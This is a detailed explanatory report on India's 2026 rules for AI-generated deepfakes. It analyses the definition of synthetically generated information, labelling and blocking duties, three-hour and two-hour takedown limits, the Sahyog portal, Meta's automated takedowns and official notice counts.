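The new group was moving towards legislation within weeks. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April that the group was set to argue for a unified legal framework covering AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to businesses that make AI systems as well as to platforms.

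Vaishnaw made the change public in June, when he called for a new law in an interview with PTI, although he acknowledged that "certain things have been done under the IT Act framework". The news site Medianama called this a reversal in a headline reposted by Azdhan (2026), *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY's own position*. Nadkarni wrote more cautiously that the interview seemed to contradict the earlier position, but that the government might just include AI in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act.

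On 3 July, Krishnan said that existing law had coped with deepfakes but might no longer be enough for AI. He told reporters that he and the minister had always said they would look at regulation "when the time is right", and that "it appears that the time is getting right", according to The Pioneer. Six days later, he said the government would start talking to interested groups and begin drafting, Nadkarni reported.

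Krishnan's account fits the statements of late 2025, which all rejected a law only for the time being, but not the statement of April 2023, which had no such condition. It also doesn't explain what changed between December and June. The Guidelines had rejected a law on the basis of "the current assessment of risks", so a new assessment would be a natural reason to change the policy. But in the remarks that news outlets quoted, neither official named a new risk or a particular failure of existing law. The age of the IT Act can't explain the timing, because the Act was already 25 years old in December.

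### Why plan a law that covers deepfakes if existing rules were coping?

Since 2024, officials had described deepfakes as a problem that the IT Rules dealt with. *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar in March 2026, named deepfakes among the threats from AI and still presented the IT Act and the criminal code as part of the answer. Seven months later, Vaishnaw made deepfakes one of the main concerns of the new paper, but none of the officials' quoted remarks explains why.

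The best-documented reason for a new law in general is that the IT Act was not written for AI. Vaishnaw gave this reason, and the Guidelines had already identified a gap in how the Act classifies AI systems. The gap remained in the summer of 2026, when the opposition MP Manish Tewari asked in Parliament whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as intermediaries. According to Nadkarni, Prasada replied that the answer depends on the service and on what the AI system does.

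That uncertainty matters for deepfakes because the threat of losing safe harbour may have little effect on a company that makes a face-swapping tool. Officials could therefore believe both that the rules work for platforms and that a law is needed for toolmakers. This inference would resolve the apparent contradiction, but Vaishnaw and Krishnan did not make the argument in their quoted remarks.

Advanced AI models may also have prompted the change, in which case deepfakes were not the main reason for it. This fits the timing. In early June, days before Vaishnaw's interview, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until the end of the month to assess their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI. Nadkarni reported that one of its deputy governors said the government was paying attention to models in the class of Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking.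 MeitY has since cited advanced models as a reason for delaying the consultation paper, according to Hindustan Times. This shows that the ministry was concerned about them in December, but it is an inference that they influenced the decision in June. If the inference is correct, officials may have added deepfakes to a law they wanted for other reasons, perhaps because voters already know about deepfakes.

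Officials may also have come to think that the rules were not working well enough. Vaishnaw's complaint in October that deepfakes were improving and a Bombay High Court hearing in August both suggest this. At the hearing, the court asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless victims went to court. But the February amendment had been in force for less than four months when Vaishnaw first called for a law, so officials had had little time to judge it.

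The ministry was also still tightening the rules. The Pioneer reported that by early July it had proposed that labels on AI-made video stay visible for the whole clip. This suggests the ministry was not fully satisfied with the labelling rule but thought it could fix this weakness without a new law.

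## Which content do the rules cover, and how must it be labelled?

The labels that MeitY wants to keep on screen for a whole video are compulsory only for synthetically generated information (SGI). Rule 2(1)(wa) of the IT Rules defines SGI without using the words "AI" or "deepfake". Under the definition, reproduced by the legal publisher SCC Online (2026), content must meet four conditions: it consists of sound, pictures or both; it was artificially created or altered with a computer; it appears real; and it shows a person or event that viewers are likely to take for a real one.

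The English text of MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, changed only the amendment's references to criminal statutes, so the definition is unchanged.

### The four conditions

The amendment's condition about form covers photographs, graphics, sound recordings, and videos with or without sound, according to LawWeb's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026). The October 2025 draft was broader. Under MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), synthetically generated information (SGI) could be any kind of "information", which would have included text.

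The creation or alteration must be artificial or algorithmic and must involve a "computer resource", a term broad enough to cover a phone, a program or an online service. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva reads this as covering older rule-based software as well as generative AI, so a face pasted into a photograph by hand in an ordinary image editor could be SGI. An unaltered recording of a human mimic, however convincing, is probably not SGI because nobody used a computer to generate or alter the voice.

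The material must also appear "real, authentic or true". King Stubb & Kasiva call this a test of perception, so it depends on how the result looks or sounds to people, not on the technique that produced it. The definition doesn't say whose perception counts. The draft covered information that "reasonably" appears authentic, but MeitY dropped that word from the final version. A court may still apply the standard of an ordinary, reasonable viewer, but a retiree and a professional video editor could disagree about the same clip. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq calls the standard subjective for this reason.

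Finally, the material must depict an individual or event so realistically that people would probably find it "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". This condition, which was not in the draft, narrows the definition considerably. A photorealistic AI picture of an empty valley, for example, probably isn't SGI because it shows no individual or event. The individual doesn't have to be anyone in particular, though. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a condensed online copy of the ministry's FAQ, gives a realistic "virtual human" as an example of SGI.

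SGI is in one respect broader than the everyday idea of a deepfake, because it doesn't have to be false or harmful, and it counts even if the person shown consented. MeitY's examples include a realistic AI reconstruction of an event. A documentary maker who accurately reconstructs a train crash with AI has therefore made SGI, and so has a studio that makes an actress look 20 years younger with her consent. Whether the material deceives anyone matters later, when a service has to decide whether to label it or block it.

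### Exclusions, and why text is outside

Phones and editing programs alter almost every picture people take, so a definition without exceptions would have covered a great deal of harmless material. The October draft had no exceptions. The final rule has three:

- **Routine or good-faith editing**, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription or compression, as long as it doesn't materially change the substance, context or meaning. ThePrint reported that the ministry's examples include steadying a shaky video and removing background noise from a recording. Blurring a face or a number plate for privacy is also on MeitY's list.
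- **Good-faith preparation of documents**, presentations, teaching material and research outputs, including material with hypothetical or illustrative content. This exclusion doesn't apply if the result is a false document or a false electronic record.
- **Work done solely to improve accessibility**, clarity, quality, translation or searchability, as long as nobody generates or manipulates a material part of the original recording. Subtitles and audio descriptions for blind users qualify.

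The word "material" makes the third exclusion hard to apply. Suppose a minister gives a speech in Hindi and the minister's office releases it in Tamil using a clone of the minister's voice. The exclusion mentions translation, and the meaning may be exactly the same. But software has generated every word that Tamil speakers hear, and the voice is arguably a material part of a speech. The wording could therefore be read either to exclude the Tamil version or not. According to the Mondaq analysis, MeitY's examples suggest the exclusions are for basic editing tools, but the text of the rule may extend further.

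The examples can't settle such questions, because the document says that it is not a legal document and doesn't change the Act or the Rules, so a court could disagree with any of them. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that MeitY was considering a separate rule that would oblige intermediaries to follow its clarifications, advisories and guidelines or risk legal action. If the ministry adopts it, platforms may have to treat this kind of guidance as binding.

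The rule and the guidance agree on text. Nishith Desai Associates (2026), a law firm that had sent MeitY comments on the draft, reports that the ministry's answers put pure text outside the definition, so a chatbot's essay needs no label, however convincing it is. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) points out that platforms must still deal with unlawful text, such as a defamatory AI-written post, under their general duties.

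Politicians use the words more loosely. On 6 August 2026 Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that the government was aware of the threat from deepfakes, "including synthetic audio, video and text", according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). His answer doesn't extend the legal definition, but it suggests that a later law could cover text.

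### What services must block

Rule 3(3) divides SGI into prohibited material, which services must try to prevent, and permitted material, which they must label. To prevent prohibited SGI, services must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated filters. This requires a serious effort, but the filters do not have to work every time.

The prohibited classes are:

- sexual and privacy-invading material, which includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and content that is obscene, pornographic, vulgar, indecent or sexually explicit;
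- false documents and false electronic records;
- material about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive, for example by misrepresenting someone's identity, voice, actions or statements, or by showing an event that never happened.

Published summaries disagree on whether content in the prohibited classes must also break some other law to be covered. LawWeb says the prohibition covers content that violates the law and falls into one of the classes. Freshfields treats the classes as examples of unlawful content, and SCC Online lists them as content that a service must block. The difference matters most for false depictions, because deceiving people is not always illegal. A fake video in which a film star praises a rival's new film might mislead fans without amounting to fraud or defamation. A service could label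 that video and leave it up on LawWeb's reading, but would have to block it on SCC Online's.

It is also unclear how much a label affects whether a clip is prohibited. A false depiction is prohibited only if it is likely to deceive, so an honest and obvious label could make an otherwise prohibited clip permissible. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with fake confessions suggests that a warning doesn't remove a video's influence. But the rule's test is deception, and a video can influence viewers who know it is fake.

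The rules prohibit sexual material, such as the images that Grok posted, even if it is labelled, because this ban does not depend on deception. The ban also appears to cover explicit AI videos of entirely invented adults.

The draft applied these duties to intermediaries that let users create or alter SGI. SCC Online's summary still describes them that way, but Nishith Desai Associates read the final version as also covering services that let users publish, send or share SGI, potentially including messaging apps and cloud storage. CCIA's *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026), a paper by a trade association for technology companies, objects that the amendment gives data centres, model developers and social networks the same duties, although companies further from the user often can't see what the user makes. The association represents companies that would have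 to pay for compliance, but the objection has some force, because a storage company can't easily put a caption on a customer's video file.

When a service learns of prohibited SGI, from a complaint or on its own, it must act quickly, for example by removing the item or suspending the account. Where the law requires it, the service must also report the offence or disclose the user's identity to the victim. It must warn users about these consequences at least every three months. Separate deadlines apply when a court, an official or a victim demands removal.

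### What the label must look like

Synthetically generated information (SGI) outside the prohibited classes may stay online if it is labelled. Pictures and videos need a notice that people can easily see, and audio must begin with a prominent spoken or other audible disclosure. The final rule sets no minimum size for the visual notice.

Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file itself) or use another technical way to record the item's origin. This should include a unique identifier for the service used to make or alter the item. Ordinary viewers see the label, while platforms and investigators can read the metadata. The service must not let users remove the label or the metadata. MeitY says this rules out buttons such as "remove watermark" or "export without metadata".

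The metadata duty makes most sense for a company whose own tool made the image. The operator of a messaging app that receives a finished file can't accurately label the app as the file's origin, and may not know which tool made it. Nishith Desai Associates' wide reading would still bring that app under Rule 3(3). The rule requires metadata only where technically feasible, which may excuse the app from adding it, but that condition doesn't apply to the visible label.

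The October draft was much stricter about size. It required a mark covering at least 10% of the visual display, or one that people could hear during the first 10% of an audio recording. On an upright phone video 1,920 pixels high, a band across the full width would have had to be at least 192 pixels high. In a 30-minute podcast, the disclosure would have fallen within the first three minutes. MeitY dropped the percentages from the final rule and left services to choose the size and format, as long as users can immediately identify the content as SGI. As a result, a platform can't prove compliance by measuring its label.

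The draft required a visible or audible mark, either a label or an identifier, whereas the final rule requires a label and, where feasible, embedded metadata. The final rule also lists prohibited classes of content, which the draft did not. The final version is therefore weaker in some respects and stronger in others. MeitY narrowed the range of content covered and relaxed the design of the label, but it extended the duties to more services and required them to block some material. CCIA complained that the ministry had added substantial obligations without consulting on them and had given companies only ten days to prepare.

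### The proposal for a label throughout the video

In April 2026, two months after the amendment took effect, MeitY proposed a stricter labelling rule for visual material. It would replace "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" for the full length of the content, according to Deccan Chronicle (2026). ThePrint noted that a label shown only in a video's opening seconds would not comply. The proposal does not bring back the 10% rule, so a small label could still comply if viewers could see it clearly throughout.

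The change would make labels harder to remove or miss. Anyone can cut the first five seconds off a video before forwarding it, and people scrolling through a feed often start watching in the middle. Trimming would not remove a continuously displayed label, although someone could still crop or blur one in the corner. The proposed wording applies only to visual display, so a cloned voice would still need just a disclosure at the start, which is easy to cut.

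MeitY added the proposal to a larger package of draft amendments that it had published on 30 March, and extended the deadline for comments from 29 April to 7 May. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the government to withdraw the package because it would treat ordinary users who comment on the news much like registered publishers. Its statement, dated 17 April, still gave the original deadline, so it probably predates the continuous-label proposal and should not be read as an objection to it.

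The proposal seems still to have been a draft in late August, with the February wording still in force. In August, Prasada told Parliament that the existing duty was clear labelling and traceable metadata, and IANS's report of the answer does not mention continuous display. On 22 August, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY might separately adopt another part of the package, the rule on following its advisories, which suggests that the whole package was still pending. This evidence is indirect and stops in August.

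### Extra duties for the largest platforms

Many deepfakes on social networks are made with outside tools and uploaded by people who do not want to label them. Rule 4(1A) addresses this problem. It applies to significant social media intermediaries (SSMIs), which are social media services with more than five million registered users in India. Freshfields lists Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, X and LinkedIn among them.

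Before an SSMI publishes an upload, it must ask the user to declare whether the item is SGI. It must then check the answer using reasonable technical measures, taking account of the item's nature, format and source. If either the declaration or the check confirms that the item is SGI, the platform must display it with a clear and prominent label. The October draft set out these steps in nearly the same words.

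MeitY's example of a declaration is "AI-generated: Yes/No", which is simpler than the test in the definition of SGI. Someone who uploads an AI cartoon would truthfully answer yes, although a cartoon isn't normally SGI. Someone who faked a photograph by hand could truthfully answer no, although the result might be SGI. A platform that relies on this question will therefore label some items unnecessarily and miss others, even if every user is honest.

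An SSMI that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that breaks the rules is treated as having failed in its duties and could lose its safe harbour. The meaning of "knowingly" is unclear. If a user lies and the platform's software misses the fake, the platform has not knowingly permitted anything in the ordinary sense. But according to the draft, a platform's responsibility includes taking proportionate measures and ensuring that no SGI appears without a declaration or label, and SCC Online's summary of the final rule contains the same two duties. A platform could meet the first duty and still breach the second if its measures miss an unlabelled fake.

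Nishith Desai Associates think an SSMI is liable only to the extent that it fails to take reasonable measures, but they say the rule doesn't make clear whether accidentally missing a fake puts its safe harbour at risk. They expect cautious platforms to label too much, which could teach users to ignore the labels. How often platforms would miss a fake depends on how well detection works.

A label under Rule 4(1A) doesn't make prohibited material acceptable. If a fraudster uploads a fake clip of the finance minister recommending an investment scheme and ticks "AI-generated", the platform knows the clip is SGI but must still consider whether Rule 3(3) prohibits it. It almost certainly does, because the clip is a deceptive investment advertisement.

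### Six cases

Brightening a dark picture of a family dinner is routine editing, and MeitY gives brightness correction as an example of what is not SGI. That could change if the edit alters the meaning of the picture. If someone brightened a photograph of a street at night until it seemed to show the street at noon, then used it to support a false account of when a riot began, the exclusion probably wouldn't apply.

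A realistic clone of a politician's voice meets all four conditions, and MeitY names voice cloning as an example. The recording is prohibited as a false depiction if it makes the politician appear to say something they never said and listeners are likely to believe it. A campaign message that the politician wrote and approved but did not record is harder to classify. It is probably permitted SGI if it opens with a clear disclosure, because listeners then know what they are hearing, but the rule does not explicitly make the speaker's consent sufficient.

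A drawing of a minister with a huge head and tiny legs is not SGI, even if AI drew it, because nobody would mistake it for the minister. But if the cartoon speaks in a convincing clone of the minister's voice, the audio alone could qualify, because the definition covers audio as well as video. It is unclear whether a platform should judge the soundtrack separately or consider the clip as a whole.

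India's IT ministry (MeitY) treats forged identity cards as prohibited synthetically generated information (SGI), and the exclusion for documents does not protect them. However, an item that falls outside the exclusion is SGI only if it shows an individual or event. An identity card with a realistic AI-made portrait does show an individual, but a forged degree certificate with only text and a seal arguably doesn't. The ministry still includes fabricated certificates, and the rule gives its reading some support by listing false documents among the prohibited classes. A court might accept that reading or might insist on the words of the definition. Either way, the law on forgery can apply to the person who made the certificate.

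**An AI-written article** is pure text, so it is outside the definition even if every sentence is false. If the article ran with a realistic AI-made photograph of an invented riot, the photograph would be SGI, and the platform would have to consider it separately. If a publisher has the article read aloud by a synthetic voice that listeners take for a human newsreader, the audio may be SGI too. The voice doesn't imitate a particular person, but MeitY's "virtual human" example suggests that it may not have to.

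A realistic satirical video may count as SGI even if nobody would believe that the event happened. The definition refers to a natural person *or* a real-world event, so on a literal reading it covers a photorealistic clip of a chief minister riding a tiger into the state assembly, because the rider looks exactly like the chief minister. Nishith Desai Associates think that clear parody may fall outside the definition and describe satire as a grey area, because viewers will differ on what looks real.

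None of the three exclusions mentions satire. If the tiger video is SGI, it is probably permitted with a label, since it is unlikely to deceive anyone. More believable satire would be riskier. A fake press conference in which the same politician announces a slightly absurd new tax could fool many viewers, especially after someone reposts it without the name of the comedy account that made it. The platform would have to decide whether the clip is permitted SGI that needs a label or a prohibited false depiction, and critics of the rules fear that it would simply remove the clip.

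## How fast must a deepfake come down, and who can demand it?

Under Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, an intermediary must remove unlawful content, or disable access to it, within three hours of receiving a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer. A platform may have to decide in that time whether a fake press conference is satire or a prohibited deception. Before 20 February 2026, the limit was 36 hours.

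An ordinary user can't trigger the three-hour limit. Tapping "report" on a deepfake counts as a complaint, and complaints have their own time limits, which range from two hours to seven days. The three-hour limit applies equally to deepfakes, typed threats and genuine intimate videos shared without permission, although ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) linked it to deepfakes in its headline. The February amendment just confirms that unlawful "information" can include synthetically generated information (SGI).

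### Was the limit still only a proposal in August?

On 6 August 2026, several news outlets reported the three-hour limit as if it were new, and some wrote that it had not yet taken effect. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described it as part of a draft open for public comment and gave the current limit as 36 hours. The article also included a post from the news agency ANI saying the ministry had already reduced the limit. A day later, Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, wrote that platforms would face the three-hour limit "if these changes take effect", but also mentioned the rules announced in February.

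Other reports from 6 August described the limit as existing law. *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline* (Pandey, 2026) said the government had reduced the deadline. IANS quoted Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, as telling the lower house of Parliament that intermediaries were "now required" to act within three hours. PTI's *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026) said an official statement that day dated the change to 10 February.

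The three-hour limit had been in force for more than five months when newspapers called it a proposal. In its official gazette notification of 10 February, MeitY (2026) replaced "thirty-six hours" in Rule 3(1)(d) with "within three hours", effective 20 February. MeitY's corrections of 26 February changed references to criminal statutes but not the time limits. Some reporters may have confused the limit with the draft amendments from March, which were probably still pending.

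### The four time limits

The February amendment shortened four limits at once. They depend on who is asking and what the content shows.

| What starts the clock | Rule | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint by or for the person shown, about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or morphed images | 3(2)(b) | 24 hours | 2 hours |
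| A user's request to remove certain other kinds of prohibited content | 3(2)(a)(i), proviso | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 3(2)(a)(i) | 15 days | 7 days |

News reports often confuse the last two rows. The New Indian Express gave 36 hours as the new limit for general grievances, but the gazette sets seven days for those and 36 hours only for certain removal requests. The official statement that PTI quoted may have caused the mistake, because it said the cut from 72 to 36 hours applied to "grievance redressal" and left out the seven-day limit. Vikaspedia, a government information portal, lists all four limits correctly.

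A video site that receives an official notice about a deepfake at 23:00 on a Monday must remove the clip by 02:00 on Tuesday. Under the old rule it would have had until 11:00 on Wednesday, so a lawyer could have spent all of Tuesday checking the notice. The amendment makes no exception for nights, weekends or public holidays, and it has no procedure for pausing the deadline while the site asks the officer to explain or correct the notice.

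If the person shown in the clip complained at the same moment, the site would have to act even sooner, by 01:00 on Tuesday. The shortest deadline in the rules therefore applies to complaints from people shown in deepfakes, who don't need a court or an official to make one. But the site's duty is slightly weaker than after an official notice, because it must take "all reasonable and practicable measures" to remove the content rather than simply remove it.

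Only the person shown in a deepfake, or someone acting for them, can use the two-hour route. For example, fake advertisements show Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, recommending an investment scheme. Her office could complain about impersonation and expect an answer within two hours. A retired man who lost his savings to the scheme couldn't use this route because the clip doesn't show him, but he could ask for its removal as misleading content. The platform would then have 36 hours, during which other people might send money.

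Singh reported that officials defended the cut by saying 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. That is plausible for investment fraud and sexual images, where each hour online can bring more victims or viewers. But the limit covers only the time between the notice and the removal, so if an official sends the notice four days after a clip goes viral, it will come too late to prevent most of the harm, even if the platform complies within minutes.

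### Which officials can send a notice?

Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*, for Reuters, that before 2023 only the courts and the IT and broadcasting ministries could order a removal, and they needed a reason such as national security or public order. Since 2023, central and state agencies, including the police, have also been able to send takedown notices for content that any law prohibits.

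MeitY restricted this power in an amendment of 22 October 2025, which took effect on 15 November. (It published the draft labelling rules on the same day, so "the October 2025 rules" can mean either document.) A notice from a government department must now come from an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank, a senior grade in the civil service, or from a director if the department has no joint secretary. In the police, the officer must be at least a deputy inspector general, who typically supervises several districts, so the officer in charge of a local police station can't send a notice, even though they may be the first to hear from a victim.

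The February amendment slightly relaxed the rules for the police by making clear that a force may have more than one authorised officer, though it kept the minimum rank. It also requires the government to authorise officers by written order, which should make it easier to check whether the sender of a notice had the power to send it.

A notice must identify the law that the content breaks, describe the unlawful act and give the item's exact web address or other location. An officer can't just call a clip a deepfake, because making a deepfake is not in itself a crime. For the fake video of a bank's head in the earlier example, the officer could cite section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation using a computer, and explain how the clip tricks people into investing. A request to remove "all fake videos of the chairman" would not satisfy the rule because it gives no location.

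Once a month, an officer of at least secretary rank, the top grade in a government department, must review the notices and check that they were necessary and proportionate. The volume makes careful review difficult. State authorities sent platforms about 244,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). If India's 28 states had sent equal shares, each would have had about 1,700 addresses to review every month. The review also comes after the platform has removed the content.

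The government can also order content blocked on specified grounds under section 69A of the IT Act. Notices under section 79, by contrast, target unlawful content in general, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) reported that a senior official said in late October that MeitY was not issuing takedown orders. About a month later, according to Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*, a film critic in Tamil Nadu learned from a notification that X had restricted a satirical post at MeitY's request. These accounts seem to conflict, but the official may have meant only section 79 notices, or the ministry's practice may have changed in between.

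### How does a notice reach the platform?

Officials send these notices through the Sahyog portal, a government website that connects them directly with platforms, telecom companies and other intermediaries. The Home Ministry launched it in October 2024, according to *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*, a statement by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF). The ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) set it up. The Home Ministry therefore runs the portal, although MeitY writes the time limits.

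An authorised officer enters a notice listing the items' web addresses, and the portal passes it to the company. The Wire examined two of the portal's user manuals, one for companies and one for government agencies. The manual for agencies explains how to request bulk removal of content and how to attach a first information report. The Wire argued that officials could do this with hardly any thought about individual posts. A form that accepts many addresses at once makes it easy to list a post without watching it, though the manual alone can't show how carefully officials work.

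Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has connected its systems to Sahyog through an application programming interface (API), which lets two computer systems exchange data. Content that officials mark on the portal can then come down from Meta's platforms without separate review by its staff, according to an Indian Express report summarised by Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, wrote that Meta made the connection to meet the three-hour limit.

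The government disputed this account. On 20 August PIB Fact Check, its fact-checking unit, called an article about automated blocking misleading, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). Alt News reported that the Press Information Bureau, the unit's parent body, said the API connection dates from 2025. If that date is right, Meta built the connection before the three-hour limit existed, so the limit can't have been the original reason for it. But the limit could have led Meta to stop checking notices by hand.

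PIB Fact Check also argued that people could not review everything on Meta's platforms, where Indian users post 78,703 items every 68 seconds, or about 100 million a day. That volume is a good reason to use software to search all posts for unlawful content, but a weaker reason to act on official notices without review. Officials sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms combined in the 153 days from March to July, or roughly 1,950 a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, about 20 people working eight-hour shifts could get through an average day's notices. Night work, surges and India's many languages would raise that number considerably, but Meta could afford the extra staff.

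On the largest platforms, a single notice can affect far more than the web addresses it lists. Under Rule 4(4), significant social media intermediaries (SSMIs) previously only had to "endeavour" to find copies of content they had removed after an official notice or court order. The February amendment deleted that word, so they must now use suitable technical measures, such as automated tools, to find content that is "exactly identical". PTI's report of the August statement described the duty more loosely, saying it covered information "similar in content" to earlier removals. The difference matters because a news report that includes ten seconds of a deepfake is similar to the deepfake but not identical to it.

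Vengattil and Kalra noted that the rules also require "appropriate human oversight" of these tools and periodic checks for accuracy and bias. The oversight requirement applies to the search for copies and doesn't oblige a company to have a person read each notice before the system acts on it.

Uploaders often don't find out who wanted their post removed. Surya and Usmani described an Instagram user in Delhi whose video on reserved seats for women disappeared with no information about who had ordered its removal. A request under India's freedom of information law for details of notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered. In an advisory on 2 December, MeitY asked platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory isn't binding and doesn't cover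 blocking orders under section 69A.

### What happens if a platform misses the limit?

A platform that misses the limit risks losing its safe harbour, but the rules set no fixed fine for each late removal. The official statement of 6 August said such companies are "liable for consequential action or prosecution" under existing law.

It is less clear how much protection a company loses. Section 79 of the IT Act removes it for the item the company failed to take down. Rule 7 more broadly withdraws it from an intermediary that "fails to observe these rules", without limiting this to one item. Since the Act ranks above the rules, a court would have good grounds for the narrower reading. A company's lawyers may still not want to argue this in court over a single video.

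An SSMI must appoint a chief compliance officer, who can personally face legal proceedings if the company doesn't carry out its duties, and a contact person whom the police can reach at any hour. Someone in the company should therefore know about the notice that arrived at 23:00 on Monday. A small web host has the same three hours but doesn't need to have anyone on duty at night, so it is more likely to miss the deadline unintentionally.

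A platform risks much less by removing too much than by removing too little. Under the February amendment, it doesn't lose its safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the rules, including content its automated tools have found. Removal may annoy the uploader, but the platform gains little from keeping a lawful post online. So the cautious choice is to remove the post even if the notice is wrong.

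### What can a person shown in a deepfake do?

Suppose a teacher finds a fake nude of herself on a social network at 21:00 on a Friday. Her fastest option is to complain to the platform's grievance officer, whom every intermediary must appoint. If she complains immediately, the platform has until 23:00 to take reasonable measures to remove the picture. She doesn't have to prove that AI made it, because the two-hour deadline covers real nude pictures as well as morphed ones, and she doesn't need to know who posted it.

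This route would have helped the women whose photographs Grok altered in January, when the limit was still 24 hours. But a victim has to find the picture before she can complain, and must complain separately to every service that hosts it. In the Babydoll Archi case, a complaint to Instagram would not have affected the pornographic websites that had indexed the woman's name.

Even if a platform responds promptly, the picture may stay online outside India. The rules allow a platform to disable access to an item instead of deleting it, and Meta often makes posts "unavailable in India". If the platform blocked the teacher's picture only in India, a cousin in Dubai could still open it. She should therefore ask for deletion, and most large platforms already ban such images worldwide under their own policies.

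If the grievance officer rejects her complaint, she can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee. The central government appoints these committees, which can overrule a platform's decision. She has 30 days to appeal, and the committee should try to decide within another 30 days, whereas the platform had two hours. An appeal may help in a dispute over whether a video is satire or impersonation, but it is far too slow for a fake nude that people are already sharing.

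The teacher can go to the police without waiting for the platform's answer or an appeal. The police can look for the person who made the picture, which the platform's complaint system can't do. An authorised police officer can also send a notice to the platform, which then has three hours to remove the picture, but the rules set no deadline for sending that notice. If she reports the picture on Saturday and a deputy inspector general sends the notice at 15:00 on Wednesday, the platform could remove the picture at 18:00 and still be on time, almost five days after she found it.

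A platform must search for identical copies of content it has removed under Rule 3(1)(d), which means after a court order or an official notice. Removing content after a complaint under the two-hour rule doesn't trigger this duty. The separate duty to block prohibited SGI may require a platform to stop the same picture from reappearing, but the duty to search for copies is worded more specifically. A victim may therefore want to use both routes, the complaint for speed and the notice for the copies. Neither will reliably catch a cropped or mirrored version, since it is no longer identical.

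She can also ask a High Court to order the removal. The court can deal with several companies in one case and decide disputed questions, such as whether an accusation is false. Its order sets the same three-hour deadline as an official notice. The main obstacles are the cost of a lawyer and the wait for a hearing.

Politicians obtained the best-known orders of 2026. The Delhi High Court's order about Raghav Chadha listed five posts. A platform can easily carry out such an order within three hours because it knows exactly what to remove, but the order doesn't by itself cover a new fake posted the next day. The Bombay High Court's August order about Nitin Gadkari and the ethanol programme shows why some people need a court rather than the two-hour route. A fake video of Gadkari is impersonation, but an AI-made graphic that accuses his family of corruption may not be. Someone has to decide whether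 the accusation is defamatory, and a platform's staff can't sensibly do that in two hours.

In the same month, the Bombay High Court asked why victims had to sue over clearly abusive material. The rules already let victims complain instead, with a two-hour deadline for removal since February and a 24-hour deadline before that. Either the complaint system works badly in practice or it doesn't cover enough of the content people want removed, and response times would help show which.

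### How many notices do officials send, and how fast do platforms act?

PIB Fact Check's figure of 298,000 URLs for March to July 2026 is the best available official count. States sent 82% of them, and I4C and other authorities sent the rest. *Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026) and *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) give about the same total. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) gives 244,000, almost certainly the states' share alone, since it is 82% of 298,000.

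Iyer, citing Reporters Without Borders, gave a lower figure of nearly 200,000 removal orders for the same months. That figure may cover only Meta, while the government's total covers all platforms. PIB Fact Check suggested that one unlawful item might appear on Meta's platforms every 68 seconds, which would make about 194,000 over five months, close to Iyer's number. Alt News also mentioned about 15,000 orders to YouTube in addition to a larger number.

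Officials are probably sending more notices now that they have a portal, more authorised officers and a shorter time limit, but the sources don't support a precise growth rate. Iyer compared the nearly 200,000 orders with 2,300 in the year to October 2025, which would be an enormous increase. But the Home Ministry's annual report, as cited by The Wire, counted 111,185 suspicious online items by 31 March 2025, so the ministry must have been counting something broader than those 2,300 orders.

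None of these counts separates deepfakes from other content. The government said that most of the unlawful content flagged by I4C over the past two years involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material or offences against women and children. Some of that must be AI-made. But I4C and the other non-state authorities together sent only 18% of the addresses, and the government's statement doesn't describe what the states sent. Surya and Usmani report that an analysis by the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital rights group, found that most of the content removed after the youth protests of 2026 was political. The sample came from one period of unrest, so it doesn't show what the states normally ask platforms to remove.

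Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more legal requests. That explanation fits the change in Rule 4(4), but India's main opposition party has gone to court over posts that it says were not copies of anything unlawful. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same period, its highest figure for India. Vengattil and Kalra found no recent figures for India on X's website.

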